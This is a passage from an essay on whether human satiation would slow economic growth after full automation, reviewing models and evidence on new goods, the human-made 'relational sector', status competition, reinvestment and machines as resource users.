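In a comment on the 2025 post, Jess Riedel objected that this is basically the Baumol effect. If people could always have made good 2 but did not think it worth having until they had plenty of good 1, growth would slow in the same way once they began to buy it. Riedel argued that the slowdown comes from the shape of the utility function and would happen with or without automation. If automation sped up progress in both goods by the same factor, growth would be faster than without automation, both before and after the change in spending. Riedel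 concluded that the past is a reasonable guide to the future.

The arithmetic is the same, as Trammell agreed in his reply, but his post describes a different cause. When economists apply the Baumol effect to AI, they usually mean that some existing good or task will be hard to automate. In his example, the technology that automates all existing production also creates something new that grows slowly. He also doubted that the past is a good guide, since full automation would change which goods people invent as well as how fast they invent them. Still, he said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the increase in productivity.

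His distinction matters less once machines can build more machines. The 2025 example assumes that people consume everything they produce, so the economy never accumulates machines. But if robots that can make either good multiply by 30% a year, output growth does not fall below 30%, even if the robots never get better at making good 2. New goods could push growth below that rate only if they required machines that are slow to build, or something machines cannot make. So the new-goods argument doesn't depend on a job that only people can do, but it still requires some kind of scarcity.

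### When every good becomes free

Nothing stops improving in the model Trammell published in August 2026. Each good in turn becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never changes.

The model has an endless series of goods, numbered by the date on which they become free. The cost of making a good falls in a straight line until it reaches zero on that date. Consuming x units of a good gives utility of 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. People have a fixed budget, which they spend on goods that are not yet free. With the budget chosen for the model, people do best by buying only goods that will be free within a year, and they buy −ln(i) units of a good that will be free in i years.

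| Years until the good is free | Units bought | Spending, as a share of its peak | Growth in quantity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 26% | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 94% | 289% |
| 0.37 | 1.0 | 100% | 272% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 63% | 434% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 13% | 2,171% |

Spending on a good first rises as it gets cheaper, then falls as people approach the ceiling on the utility it can give them. In the last days before a good becomes free, its quantity grows enormously, but people spend so little on it that this hardly affects the average. Spending multiplied by growth is the same in every row, so all goods on sale contribute equally to output growth, which always totals 400% a year. A year later, the rows hold different goods but the same numbers.

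The 400% is an instantaneous rate, which, compounded continuously, makes output about 55 times as large after one year. That is far beyond explosive growth, but the model works equally well with a low rate. Its growth rate equals 400% divided by the number of years a good takes to go from its first sale to being free. Output would grow by 4% a year, not far from today's rate, if that took a century, and by 30% a year if it took about 13 years.

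The model gives no reason to expect slow growth after automation. In it, growth can stay constant while the quantity of each good grows explosively. If AI made new goods become free a decade after their first sale instead of a century, measured growth would rise from 4% to 40%. The fixed budget is also a strong assumption, since a fully automated economy could keep building more machines.

Trammell gives the example of books. Anyone can open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively guesses that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since their birth rates fell. Bessen documented a rise and fall in spending on cloth, steel and cars, which fits this idea. But evidence from three industries cannot establish that successive peaks in spending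 on different goods add up to a constant growth rate for a whole economy.

### Steady growth from a steady flow of new goods

Horii also derives steady growth, but he assumes nearly the opposite about individual goods. In his theory, each good improves more and more slowly as it ages, and the same number of new goods arrives each year. Neither the number of goods nor the quantity or quality of any one good grows exponentially.

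Measured growth can still continue forever if new goods keep arriving, each good's quality-adjusted price falls relative to those of newer goods as the good ages, and people don't spend too much on very old goods. Young goods that are still improving then always take the same share of spending, because a newer good replaces each one that matures.

In the simplest version of the theory, long-run growth is

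g = β(ψ − ε)/(1 − ε)

where β is the rate at which a brand-new good improves, ψ measures how much past improvements help producers make further ones, and ε is the price elasticity of demand. The formula holds when ε is below ψ and ψ is at most 1. In one numerical illustration, Horii uses β = 4%, ψ = 0.9 and ε = 0.8, which gives growth of 2% a year. If ε were 0.9, people would spend so much on old goods that barely improve that long-run growth would be zero.

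The formula does not include the number of new goods per year. If researchers became 10% more productive, the economy would eventually get 10% more new goods every year, but growth would rise only temporarily. In the long run there would also be 10% more existing goods, so new goods would make up the same proportion of the economy. In this theory, AI would raise long-run growth if it improved each good faster, but not if it only invented more kinds of goods. With the other numbers unchanged, growth of 30% would require new goods to improve by 60% a year instead of 4%.

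In the illustration, a good's rate of improvement takes 250 years to halve, which is hard to reconcile with real products. Horii makes the theory more flexible by letting goods become obsolete. People then abandon old goods sooner, which raises growth because their spending shifts to goods that are still improving quickly. Advertising that made new products seem better than they are would have the same effect. In an extreme case where people value goods only for being new, utility stays constant while measured output grows forever.

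Without obsolescence, the theory implies that growth statistics understate how much people gain. Horii asks whether a reader would agree to live 200 years ago with an unlimited budget. Someone who refuses would value the goods invented since then more than any amount of the goods available at the time. With the numbers in the illustration, it takes less than 200 years for people to prefer the new goods this strongly, while measured growth remains at 2%.

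Like Trammell's examples, the theory leaves out growth from building more machines, since production uses only labour and the population is constant.

### What new goods have been worth

Nathan Rothschild was the richest person in the world in the 1830s, and died of an infection in 1836. Trammell and Jones use his case to show that a person can have more than enough of everything available to buy and still lack something very valuable. Better price statistics would not solve the problem of valuing such new goods. The usual method is to ask how much income would make up for not having the good, but Trammell argued in an earlier talk that for some goods no income would be enough.

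Trammell and Jones instead infer well-being from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This value equals the utility people expect from the rest of their lives divided by the marginal utility of a dollar. The Euler equation shows how fast the marginal utility of a dollar falls, so lifetime utility grows at the rate

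v + ρ − i

where v is the growth rate of the value of a statistical life, ρ is impatience and i is the interest rate. Between 1940 and 2024 the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars. With an average interest rate of 4.7% and impatience of 1%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year and ended almost seven times as high. A second calculation, in which the value of life rises in line with income, gives a fivefold increase. Applying a fixed utility function with a ceiling to the growth in consumption gives only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones interpret the difference as a sign that new and better goods have raised the ceiling.

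The estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate used. Raising the rate by one percentage point lowers annual growth in utility by one point, which more than halves the result over 84 years. The main calculation uses a rate one point above the return on US Treasury bills. With a rate four points above that return, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940.

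The timing is also odd. In the sevenfold estimate, all of the increase comes before 1980, and utility then falls by 0.5% a year through the decades that brought the internet and the smartphone. This may be because the data come from different sources. The figures up to 1980 are based on the wages of young men in dangerous jobs, while the 2024 figure comes from the Department of Transportation. Trammell worried in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that little could be learned from combining values estimated in such different ways.

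People may also pay more to avoid death for reasons unrelated to better lives, such as declining belief in heaven. The paper describes its calculation as "just suggestive," according to James Pethokoukis's *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (2026). The calculation is some evidence that people have gained much more from new goods than consumption statistics imply, but it has no direct bearing on how fast output will grow.

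### How high growth could go

Trammell starts his own forecast from the rate at which octopuses reproduce. Some can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and robots that copied themselves at that speed would make the economy grow about a million to ten million times as fast as today. He considers this a natural central case for a fully automated economy. He thinks the physical limit is probably much higher, because a long chain of specialised factories could make robots, whereas each octopus has to grow from a single egg. The comparison assumes plentiful natural resources.

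Robots could also do whatever people would have done anyway, only faster. At 100 times human speed, they could fit the next thousand years of inventions into ten years. Trammell finds this argument powerful but sees two gaps in it. Some research may consist of steps that must happen in sequence and cannot be sped up. Machines might also change which goods appear, rather than only making the same goods appear sooner.

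If full automation happens, he puts a 50% chance on peak growth of between ten times and a trillion times today's rate. He defines peak growth as a rate that lasts until the economy has grown at least tenfold. He puts a 25% chance on anything lower, including growth slower than today's.

The range is this wide mainly because nobody knows what extremely rich people would want. After 25 years of 30% growth, people would be further from today's middle class, in some sense, than today's middle class is from bare subsistence. He says he has no idea whether they would want larger quantities or more variety. Slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could also hold growth back for two or three decades.

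He then adds his one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply keeps growth from rising more than tenfold. The combined chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate is 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3), or one half. His median forecast is therefore a peak of about 30% a year, which is the threshold for explosive growth.

He seems to take new goods more seriously than he did in 2025, when he did not consider them a very strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation. By August 2026, they were the bottleneck that stood out most to him, because inventors can keep creating new ones forever. But none of his examples shows how quickly the machines that make the new goods would multiply.

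## Relative wants and goods valued because people made them

The fourth premise of Vollrath's objection is that relative wants, which depend on what other people have, would not restore fast growth. If such wants have no limit, people could keep spending after they had enough of everything they wanted for its own sake.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as hunger, which people feel whatever their neighbours' situation, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them puts them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because it takes more to stand out as the general standard of living rises. He still expected people to satisfy absolute needs within about a century and then work perhaps 15 hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States have risen about as much as he predicted,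 yet full-time employees work more than twice those hours. Competition with neighbours could be one reason, and the many goods invented since 1930 could be another.

The economist Fred Hirsch doubted that growth could satisfy relative wants. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he used the term "positional goods" for things like senior jobs and quiet places near a city, which are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or which crowding spoils. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better. Similarly, a degree helps less in getting a job once most applicants have one.

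### Keeping up with everyone else

In a simple formula for relative wants, a person's utility is

U = u(c) + k × c/C

where c is the person's own consumption, C is the average consumption of other people, and k measures how much the comparison matters. If everyone's consumption doubles, c/C stays at 1, so the second term adds nothing to anybody's utility. Each person can still get ahead by consuming more while the others stand still, so an extra unit is worth u′(c) + k/C to the person who consumes it.

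Suppose people value extra consumption only for how it compares with other people's, so u′(c) is zero. An extra unit is then worth k/C, which falls by about 1% when average consumption, C, rises by 1%, as it would with logarithmic utility. So θ is effectively 1. With a return on capital of 50% and impatience of 1%, the Euler equation gives growth of 49% a year. People save to get ahead of one another, but their relative positions don't change because everyone does the same.

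Even a weak relative want can eventually have this effect. The table adds a relative want with k = 0.01 to the exponential utility case (a = 2), in which growth faded as people got richer.

| Average consumption | Part of an extra unit's value due to the relative want | Growth with the relative want | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 25% | 24.5% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 12% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 79% | 20% | 6.1% |
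| 6 | 99% | 45% | 4.1% |

Growth slows at first, then speeds up again because ordinary wants fade much faster than the relative want. The first and last rows are about ten years apart. A researcher who estimated θ at the start would hardly notice the relative want.

These growth rates are not forecasts, because people would have to save nearly everything they produced, as with logarithmic utility. Real people also compare some purchases more than others. Someone may envy a neighbour's house, for example, without caring what the neighbour spends on heating.

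### Competing for things machines can and cannot make

The formula treats consumption as a single good that machines can make. If neighbours compete over the size of their houses, robots can build larger ones and output grows. But there is only one plot closest to the beach, so competing for it only raises the price paid to the seller.

Suppose the output of machine-made goods grows by 30% a year and these goods take 80% of spending, while the other 20% goes on a fixed number of beach plots. Total output grows by 0.8 × 30%, or 24% a year. If competition for the plots raises their share of spending to 80%, growth falls to 0.2 × 30%, or 6%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, this shift would take about 11 years. By then people would have 16 times as many machine-made goods, and a plot would cost 256 times as much in terms of those goods. Growth can therefore fall towards zero even if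 there is no limit to how much people are willing to spend.

Relative wants can also change what researchers work on. Cooper, García-Peñalosa and Funk (2001), in *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth*, modelled an economy with ordinary goods, which people value for their own sake, and status goods, which they value only in comparison with what others own. As people get richer, further improvements in ordinary goods matter less to them, so companies shift more of their research to status goods. People's utility then grows more slowly and can fall.

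Well-being can fall even as output grows, because better status goods give no one an advantage when everyone has them, but making them still uses resources. For example, if an economy's measured output doubles while the share going to ordinary goods drops from 80% to 30%, people end up with a quarter less of the goods they value for their own sake. Status competition over things machines can make could produce explosive growth that leaves nobody better off. Full automation would make a loss less likely, since a fast-growing number of machines could supply more of both kinds of goods.

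### The relational sector

Davidson put a version of this argument to Vollrath. Some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the American average, so the world economy could grow enormously just by everyone else catching up with them. Vollrath answered that Jeff Bezos had roughly 60,000 times his own wealth but certainly not 60,000 times as many refrigerators or cars. He said Bezos probably bought things that were slow to make by design, such as a suit from yarn that Peruvian villagers had spun by hand. In what he called pure speculation, Vollrath guessed that if AI raised productivity quickly in some industries, people would deliberately turn to traditional methods in others, and sellers would advertise their goods as inefficient.

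In his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas developed a similar idea in much more detail. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. His examples include the work of nurses, teachers, therapists, personal chefs and tailors as well as artists. He expects the sector to take a growing share of spending as machines make other things cheap.

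Imas opens with the example of Starbucks. Coffee is easy to make by machine, and the company spent years automating its shops and cutting staff. It then decided this was a mistake, hired more baristas and brought back ceramic cups and handwritten notes. One company's change of strategy is weak evidence, and its machines were far less capable than those of a fully automated economy would be. Imas also cites American spending data from 2022. The richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the gap was larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

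Imas expects demand for goods valued because people made them to keep growing. He draws on the literary scholar René Girard, who held that people want things because other people want them. Imas argues that such wants are hard to satisfy fully because they are comparative, so spending on these goods should rise faster than income. He concedes that demand may still have a ceiling, since people's time is limited.

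This explanation fits some of his examples better than others. A collector may want a painting because nobody else can have it. But a patient wants a kind nurse whether or not other patients have one, and has little use for ten. Demand for care could therefore reach a limit, like demand for refrigerators, even if patients always insisted on human nurses.

The supply of human attention is also limited. Each hour of one-to-one teaching a person receives takes an hour of someone else's time, so the amount per person cannot keep rising. Imas mainly argues that spending and jobs need not collapse after automation. If he is right, people will keep spending, but growth will slow as it does with the beach plots, much as Vollrath predicted.

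Some human work is easy to copy. A singer can record a song once and sell it to a billion people. Whether such copies satisfy the desire for human-made things depends on how much buyers care about having something others don't.

### Experiments on exclusivity

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this directly. In the simplest version of their theory, with two people, an object is worth

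v₁ + α(v₂ − v₁)

to its owner, where v₁ is the owner's own taste for it, v₂ is the taste of somebody who cannot have it, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The second term counts only if the other person wants the object more. If α is 0.5, a print that the owner would otherwise value at $4 is worth $7 when someone who would pay $10 has to go without.

In their first experiment, 118 people in groups of four, six or eight could buy a T-shirt made specially for the laboratory. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and a randomly drawn price decided who bought one, so nobody could gain by understating. There were enough shirts for everyone. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 in groups where nobody was barred and $5 among people still allowed to buy in the other groups.

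In a second experiment, with 274 people, the experimenter auctioned a single shirt. Barring two of the six bidders at random raised average bids by nearly 60%, even though it reduced competition. When the experimenter instead barred the people who wanted the shirt least, bids rose much less. This suggests that buyers value having something that others want.

The third experiment tested this more closely. Imas and Madarász offered 446 people online the chance to buy a print of a painting by one of the two economists. Each was in a group with three others, some of whom might be barred from buying. Participants who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did offered an average of $3.67 when one person might be barred and $4.35 when all three might be. Of these participants, 51% offered more as the number who might be barred rose, but 20% offered less. Among participants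 who knew that the others wanted the print less than they did, that number made no significant difference to offers.

In the last experiment, 100 people stated what they would pay for the print both if everyone could buy it and if a random 40 of them could not. The median rose 50%, from $4 to $6, though Imas describes this in his essay as nearly a doubling.

These experiments are good evidence that many people will pay more for something others cannot have, but weak evidence that such wants can never be fully satisfied, because the sums were a few dollars and nobody's income changed. The theory does not imply that these wants are unlimited either. Imas and Madarász assume that everyone's ordinary taste for each good has an upper limit, and the extra value of exclusivity can never exceed other people's unmet desire, so it is limited too. It also disappears if everybody who wants the good already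 has enough of it. Exclusivity could absorb ever more spending only if there were ever more goods that other people want and cannot get.

Companies have a reason to create such goods. In the last experiment, a seller would have earned more by turning away 40 customers at random, as long as each print cost at least $2 to make. Luxury brands have destroyed undamaged products worth millions to protect their exclusivity. So a good that machines could make in any quantity might stay scarce because its maker limits the supply. Spending on it would rise through higher prices, which would add little or nothing to real output.

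### Human-made and machine-made goods

A good can be exclusive without human work. The T-shirts in the experiments were not handmade, and a fully automated factory could make a single copy of anything. Imas's case for the relational sector relies on a further experiment that he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-made print by only 21%. Imas takes this to mean that people see anything AI has made as reproducible, however few copies exist.

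He later gave a different account of the result. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the price of human-made prints fell a lot if there were 500 copies, while for AI prints the number made "no difference". Both accounts suggest that exclusivity matters more for human-made art. They differ on whether exclusivity adds any value to AI-made art, which matters if machines are to supply status goods.

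Buyers sometimes pay high prices for art made with AI. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that the *Augmented Intelligence* auction raised $728,784, including $277,200 for a work by Refik Anadol. But Anadol is a well-known human artist who uses AI, so that price may partly reflect his reputation.

Many other studies have found that people think less of creative work when they believe a machine made it. According to the review in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people liked the same paintings less when they were labeled as made by AI instead of by a human, and rated them as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. The label had an effect even when participants said they could not tell the two kinds of work apart. Researchers explain this by the effort people see in human work, the connection to its maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind. Much of this evidence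 consists of ratings, which cost the participants nothing. In an article on another set of experiments, Columbia Business School suggests that human artists may be able to keep their prices up if they clearly distinguish their work from AI-generated pieces.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no such premium when people spent their own earnings on computer games. In three studies with 1,025 participants, amateurs and creative professionals each designed games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. Another AI system designed games alone, sending one message to the same agent with no chance to test the result. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game and 37 cents to play an amateur's. The professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's.

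Across the studies, buyers who were not told who had designed a game would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones. Buyers who were told would pay 6.0 cents more, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Buyers also paid no more when they learned that their money would go to the human designer. Those who saw the labels remembered them correctly for 93% of the games, so they had not ignored them. Those who did not see the labels thought the human and AI games equally likely to be human-made, so they had not guessed which were which.

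This result is a serious problem for the idea that people will pay extra for any product a person helped make. The study is a weaker test of the relational sector as Imas describes it, because the AI agent wrote the code for every game and amateurs each contributed only 60 words of instructions on average. Buyers never met the designers and played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to music or books by famous artists, and note that familiarity between maker and buyer might have more effect than a label.

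None of these experiments covers care, teaching or medicine, which make up most of the relational sector. One proposal from Patel's interview with Imas was to ask people what they would pay for a medical visit that machines handled entirely, and what they would pay if a doctor still delivered the diagnosis. Imas said economists have no such data.

### Singers, doctors and new machine-made goods

Trammell, who took part in the same interview, doubts that the relational sector will grow much even if people do value human work. He imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. Knowing only the goods of the time, this person might have expected people to get enough horses, yogurt and yurts and then spend all their money on singers. Instead, inventors gave people many other things to buy, and the share of spending on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects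 something similar after full automation, though he said it could go either way.

He made a related criticism in a comment on Imas's essay. At any given time the rich spend a larger share of their money on human work than the poor do, and this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they still spend almost nothing on human performers. How billionaires spend today may therefore be a poor guide to what everyone would buy with the same income a century from now, when new machine-made goods will be on sale.

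Imas replied that performers are the wrong example. A doctor's job includes many tasks, and machines could take over the paperwork while patients still paid for a human to explain the diagnosis and comfort them. He also thinks today's rich are more informative than medieval ones, because today's rich already have cheap machine-made alternatives to most things and still choose human services. Trammell was not persuaded, because the machine-made goods that rich people would prefer to those services may not exist yet.

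Their disagreement is partly about how much to include. People spend almost nothing on performers, whereas the sectors on Imas's broader list employ nearly 50 million Americans. But people who hire an accountant or a nurse today often have no machine alternative, so current employment doesn't show how much of the spending is for human contact. If the human part grew by 1% a year and everything else by 30%, the human part would have to make up about 70% of all spending to bring overall growth down to 10%. These sectors' share today would be far smaller than that, even if people had to do every task in them.

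Imas acknowledged to Patel that his argument works only if human workers are not like horses. People who used horses for transport cared about getting somewhere, so an engine could replace the horse. The relational sector can be large only if, in enough jobs, replacing the person makes the service less valuable.

People's tastes may also change, and some may come to regard an AI therapist as better than a human one. Imas considers this an open question but suspects that the preference for people will last, because those who have it are more likely to find partners and have children. Patel objected that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Natural selection would in any case take many generations, far longer than a few decades of explosive growth. If people accepted machines as therapists, teachers and companions, robots could expand the supply of these services like any other,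 and growth would not slow as Imas's argument implies.

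## Spending on investment, research and rivalry

Companies buy machines, laboratories buy equipment and governments buy weapons. The fifth premise of Vollrath's objection is that no such spending would replace household consumption once people had enough. This premise fails if somebody has a lasting reason to keep buying.

### New machines count as output

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) breaks down US GDP in mid-2018, when it was running at $20.4 trillion a year. Household consumption made up 68%, investment 18% and government spending 17%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the US imported more than it exported. About $3.3 trillion of capital wore out each year, so much of the investment only replaced old equipment.

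Vollrath told Davidson that Jeff Bezos puts most of his income back into investments, which Vollrath said are not part of GDP. That is true only of buying existing assets. If Bezos buys shares from another investor, nobody produces anything. But if a company spends its profits on a new data centre, the data centre counts as output while the company is building it, whether or not it ever serves a customer.

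Output can grow while household consumption stays flat. Suppose an economy has 1,000 machines, and each can make half a unit of consumer goods or half a new machine a year. Households want only 250 units of consumer goods a year. The owners use the remaining capacity to build new machines, which never wear out.

| Year | Consumer goods | New machines | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
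| 0 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 25% |
| 5 | 250 | 1,898 | 2,148 | 44% |
| 10 | 250 | 14,416 | 14,666 | 49% |

Production of new machines grows by 50% a year throughout. At first, half of output is new machines and half is consumption, which stays flat, so output grows by 25%. As consumption becomes a negligible share of output, output growth approaches 50%. Satiation speeds up growth in this example if the owners keep building machines.

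Investment can also grow faster than consumption for technical reasons. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines without human labour, but making consumer goods still requires it. In one version, 1% more machines raises consumption by α%, where α is less than 1. If α is one third and the number of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year. If 60% of the machines are building other machines, investment accounts for a third of spending, and output grows by about 17% a year. They set this version aside because it relies on one exact mathematical form.

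Trammell defines real GDP as what real consumption would be if people saved nothing, so even machines that nobody needs count toward it. By that definition, the economy in the table produces 14,666 units in year 10 because it could make that many consumer goods, even though households would have no use for 98% of them.

### Wealth as an end in itself

People who value machines only for the consumer goods they will eventually make have no reason to build more once they have all the goods they want. This is why the households in Saint-Paul's model stop saving. But some people may also like being rich for its own sake, which would give them a reason to keep saving.

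In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) argued that the richest American households save for reasons beyond later consumption. In the standard model, people build up savings while they work and spend them in retirement. When Carroll simulated this model, its richest 1% owned far less than the real richest 1%, even if he assumed that the simulated households were completely patient. The real richest 1% also kept their wealth in old age. They could have exchanged it for annuities, which pay an income until death and leave nothing behind. The average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities, pensions and its home, but the richest 1% held only 10% in these forms.

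A wish to leave money to children does not explain this well either. In a 1992 survey, only 2% of the richest households said leaving an inheritance was their most important reason for saving, and 4% put it among their top five. Among wealthy elderly people, 23% of those with children said they had spent more than their income that year, compared with none of those without children, though the surveys included very few childless people.

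Carroll's explanation is that people value wealth itself, or something that comes with it. In his simplest model, a person with lifetime resources w consumes c of them and gets utility

−1/c + ln(w − c + 1)

where w − c is the wealth the person never spends. The marginal utility of consumption is 1/c², and that of unspent wealth is 1/(w − c + 1). Consumption is worth more to a poor person, so anyone with less than one unit spends everything. But its value falls faster as people get richer. Somebody with 10 units leaves 71% unspent, somebody with 100 leaves 90%, and somebody with 10,000 leaves 99%.

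Nobody in this model has a bliss point, a level of consumption beyond which they want no more. If people did have one, even a slight liking for wealth would lead them to save every additional dollar once they reached it. Carroll notes that this liking could come from a desire for power or status, pride in running a business, or plans to give the money away, all of which would affect saving in much the same way as greed.

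Much of this evidence consists of quotations and small surveys, and Carroll chose the utility function to fit the facts. People who want wealth also won't necessarily build new machines. Carroll points out that many luxuries of the rich, such as art, estates and sports teams, are also assets. If satiated people competed for old paintings and land, they would raise prices without raising output. They would have more reason to build machines after full automation, because an owner whose machines earn 50% a year gets richer much faster by building more machines than by collecting art.

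Luo, Nie and Zou find in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality* (2021) that a desire for wealth lowers the real interest rate. People who enjoy owning wealth will accept a lower return on it, so they might keep building machines after scarce land or energy has made doing so unprofitable for everyone else.

### Research into health

Vollrath conceded to Davidson that people might always want better health, and so might keep building robots to improve it. This would keep the economy growing only if medical research could use ever more machines.

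It might, because discoveries tend to get harder. In the standard model of research that Trammell and Korinek use, technology improves at a rate proportional to

R^λ / A^β

where R is the amount of resources used for research and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much additional resources help, and β how quickly research gets harder. For technology to improve at a steady rate g, research resources must grow at g × β/λ. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for λ/β. If this held for medicine, steady medical progress of 10% a year would require research resources to grow by 30% a year. Once research made up most of the economy, a demand for steady progress in health would be enough to keep output growing explosively.

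But more machines might not speed up research. Trammell and Korinek also discuss models in which progress can't exceed a certain rate, no matter how many researchers there are, perhaps because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A trial of whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives could take decades. In that case people would still want better health, but building more machines wouldn't help them get it.

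The value of a longer life might also have a limit. Suppose every year of life is worth 1, people discount the future by 1% a year, and their risk of death is a constant h each year. The expected value of their remaining life is then

1 / (0.01 + h)

This is 50 if the yearly risk is 1%, 67 if it is 0.5% and 80 if it is 0.25%. It cannot exceed 100, even for someone who cannot die. Each halving of the risk is worth less than the one before, but always worth something. People who have enough of everything else give up nothing they value when they pay for research, so they would have reason to keep paying as long as it made any progress.

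### Military competition

The Baumol effect implies that countries should spend a smaller share of their income on weapons as machines make weapons cheaper. Davidson doubted this, because a country that wants more influence than its rivals may spend more on its forces when they become cheaper to expand. Vollrath agreed with Davidson.

Suppose two countries start with equal output. The people of one have all they want and let its economy stop growing, while the other's economy grows by 30% a year. After ten years the second economy is almost 14 times as large, and the second country could easily outspend the first on defense. The first country's government therefore has a reason to keep the economy growing even if no household wants anything more. Trammell likewise warns in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation, the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow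 all others combined and become a military threat to them.

A state preparing for a distant conflict would do better to build factories before weapons. At a return of 50% a year, resources that could buy 100 weapons today could buy about 760 after five years of reinvestment. Military competition can therefore lead to growth throughout the economy. But a state that delays buying weapons is vulnerable in the meantime.

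Military demand depends on continued rivalry. A government that can already destroy any attacker may see little use for more weapons, and rivals can agree to limit them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. A war could also destroy much of the capital the two sides built. Since security is largely relative, two countries that both double their forces may be no safer than before.

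### Owners who never stop reinvesting

Most people may not care much about wealth, research or military power. But if a few people do and reinvest everything they earn, they could eventually own most of the economy's capital.

Suppose a group that starts with 1% of all wealth earns 30% a year and reinvests all of it, while everyone else's wealth stays constant. After t years, the ratio of the group's wealth to everyone else's is

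1.3^t / 99

| Years | Group's share of all wealth | Growth in total wealth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 12% | 3.7% |
| 18 | 53% | 16% |
| 26 | 90% | 27% |
| 35 | 99% | 29.7% |

The group holds half of all wealth after about 18 years. Satiation among the other 99% delays very fast growth by about 25 years but does not prevent it. Even a group that starts with a millionth of all wealth would own half after 53 years. The group's share grows much more slowly when people differ less in how much they save. If everyone else's wealth grew by 25% a year, the group that starts with 1% of wealth would need 117 years to reach half, but by then the economy would already have been growing fast for more than a century.

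In the interview with Patel, Trammell compares a person who has all they want with one who wants to explore the universe or turn their head into a "galaxy brain." If both act rationally, the second person saves more and eventually has most of the wealth. Patel observes that some very rich people already behave like this. Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but he would rather have the company build data centres. Patel thinks competition would similarly favour companies that reinvest, because they grow larger and make up more of the economy.

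Large fortunes have not taken over the economy in the past. According to Trammell, this is because machines needed workers. As the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. Full automation would remove this limit, so history is a poor guide to what would happen afterwards.

The calculation still requires secure property, no taxes, and a return that stays at 30% however many machines exist. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell discusses several things that could interfere:

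- **Heirs who spend the money.** This matters less at a return of 30%, since 18 years is shorter than a generation. Owners could also put their wealth in trusts or use AI systems to bind their heirs.
- **Taxes on capital and inheritances.** A tax of 23% of wealth a year would cancel growth of 30%. A tax of 10% would delay the point at which the group owns half of all wealth from 18 years to about 29, if the people who received the revenue spent it.
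- **Minimum spending rules.** American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year. At a return of 30%, a foundation that did so would still grow by more than 23%, so a rule would have to be far stricter to have much effect.
- **Bad luck.** Someone who bets everything each year on a venture that has an even chance of tripling the money or losing it all earns 50% a year on average. But the chance of having any money left after ten years is about one in a thousand. The people who come to own most of the capital must therefore also avoid excessive risks.

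Countries would find it hard to keep taxes high if each set its own. Trammell calculates that if investors put all new investment into a country with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much capital as its rival after around a decade at a return of 5%, but after no more than a year at a return of 100%.

Imas raised a different objection in the interview. He argued that once people are satiated with what capital produces, the return on it will fall and the rich will have less reason to invest. This is right for a company that sells consumer goods, because satiated customers will not pay for more of them. It does not apply to an owner who wants machines for their own sake or for a project such as exploring space, because a robot that can build half a robot a year can do so whatever consumers want. The selection argument therefore works only if some owners have plans that do not depend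 on selling to satiated people.

### Machines as buyers

AI systems might also want resources for themselves. Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both as entities that use resources to maintain, improve or copy themselves, and that supply work. In slightly simplified form, his model is

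Xₕ + Xₘ = F(Lₕ, Lₘ, T)

where Xₕ and Xₘ are the resources that humans and machines use, Lₕ and Lₘ are the work they do, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land. If people were satiated, Xₕ would stop rising, but output could keep growing through Xₘ. Korinek concludes that an economy with only machines in it is possible. The machines would not have to be conscious. As he explains in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, machines use electricity much as humans consume food.

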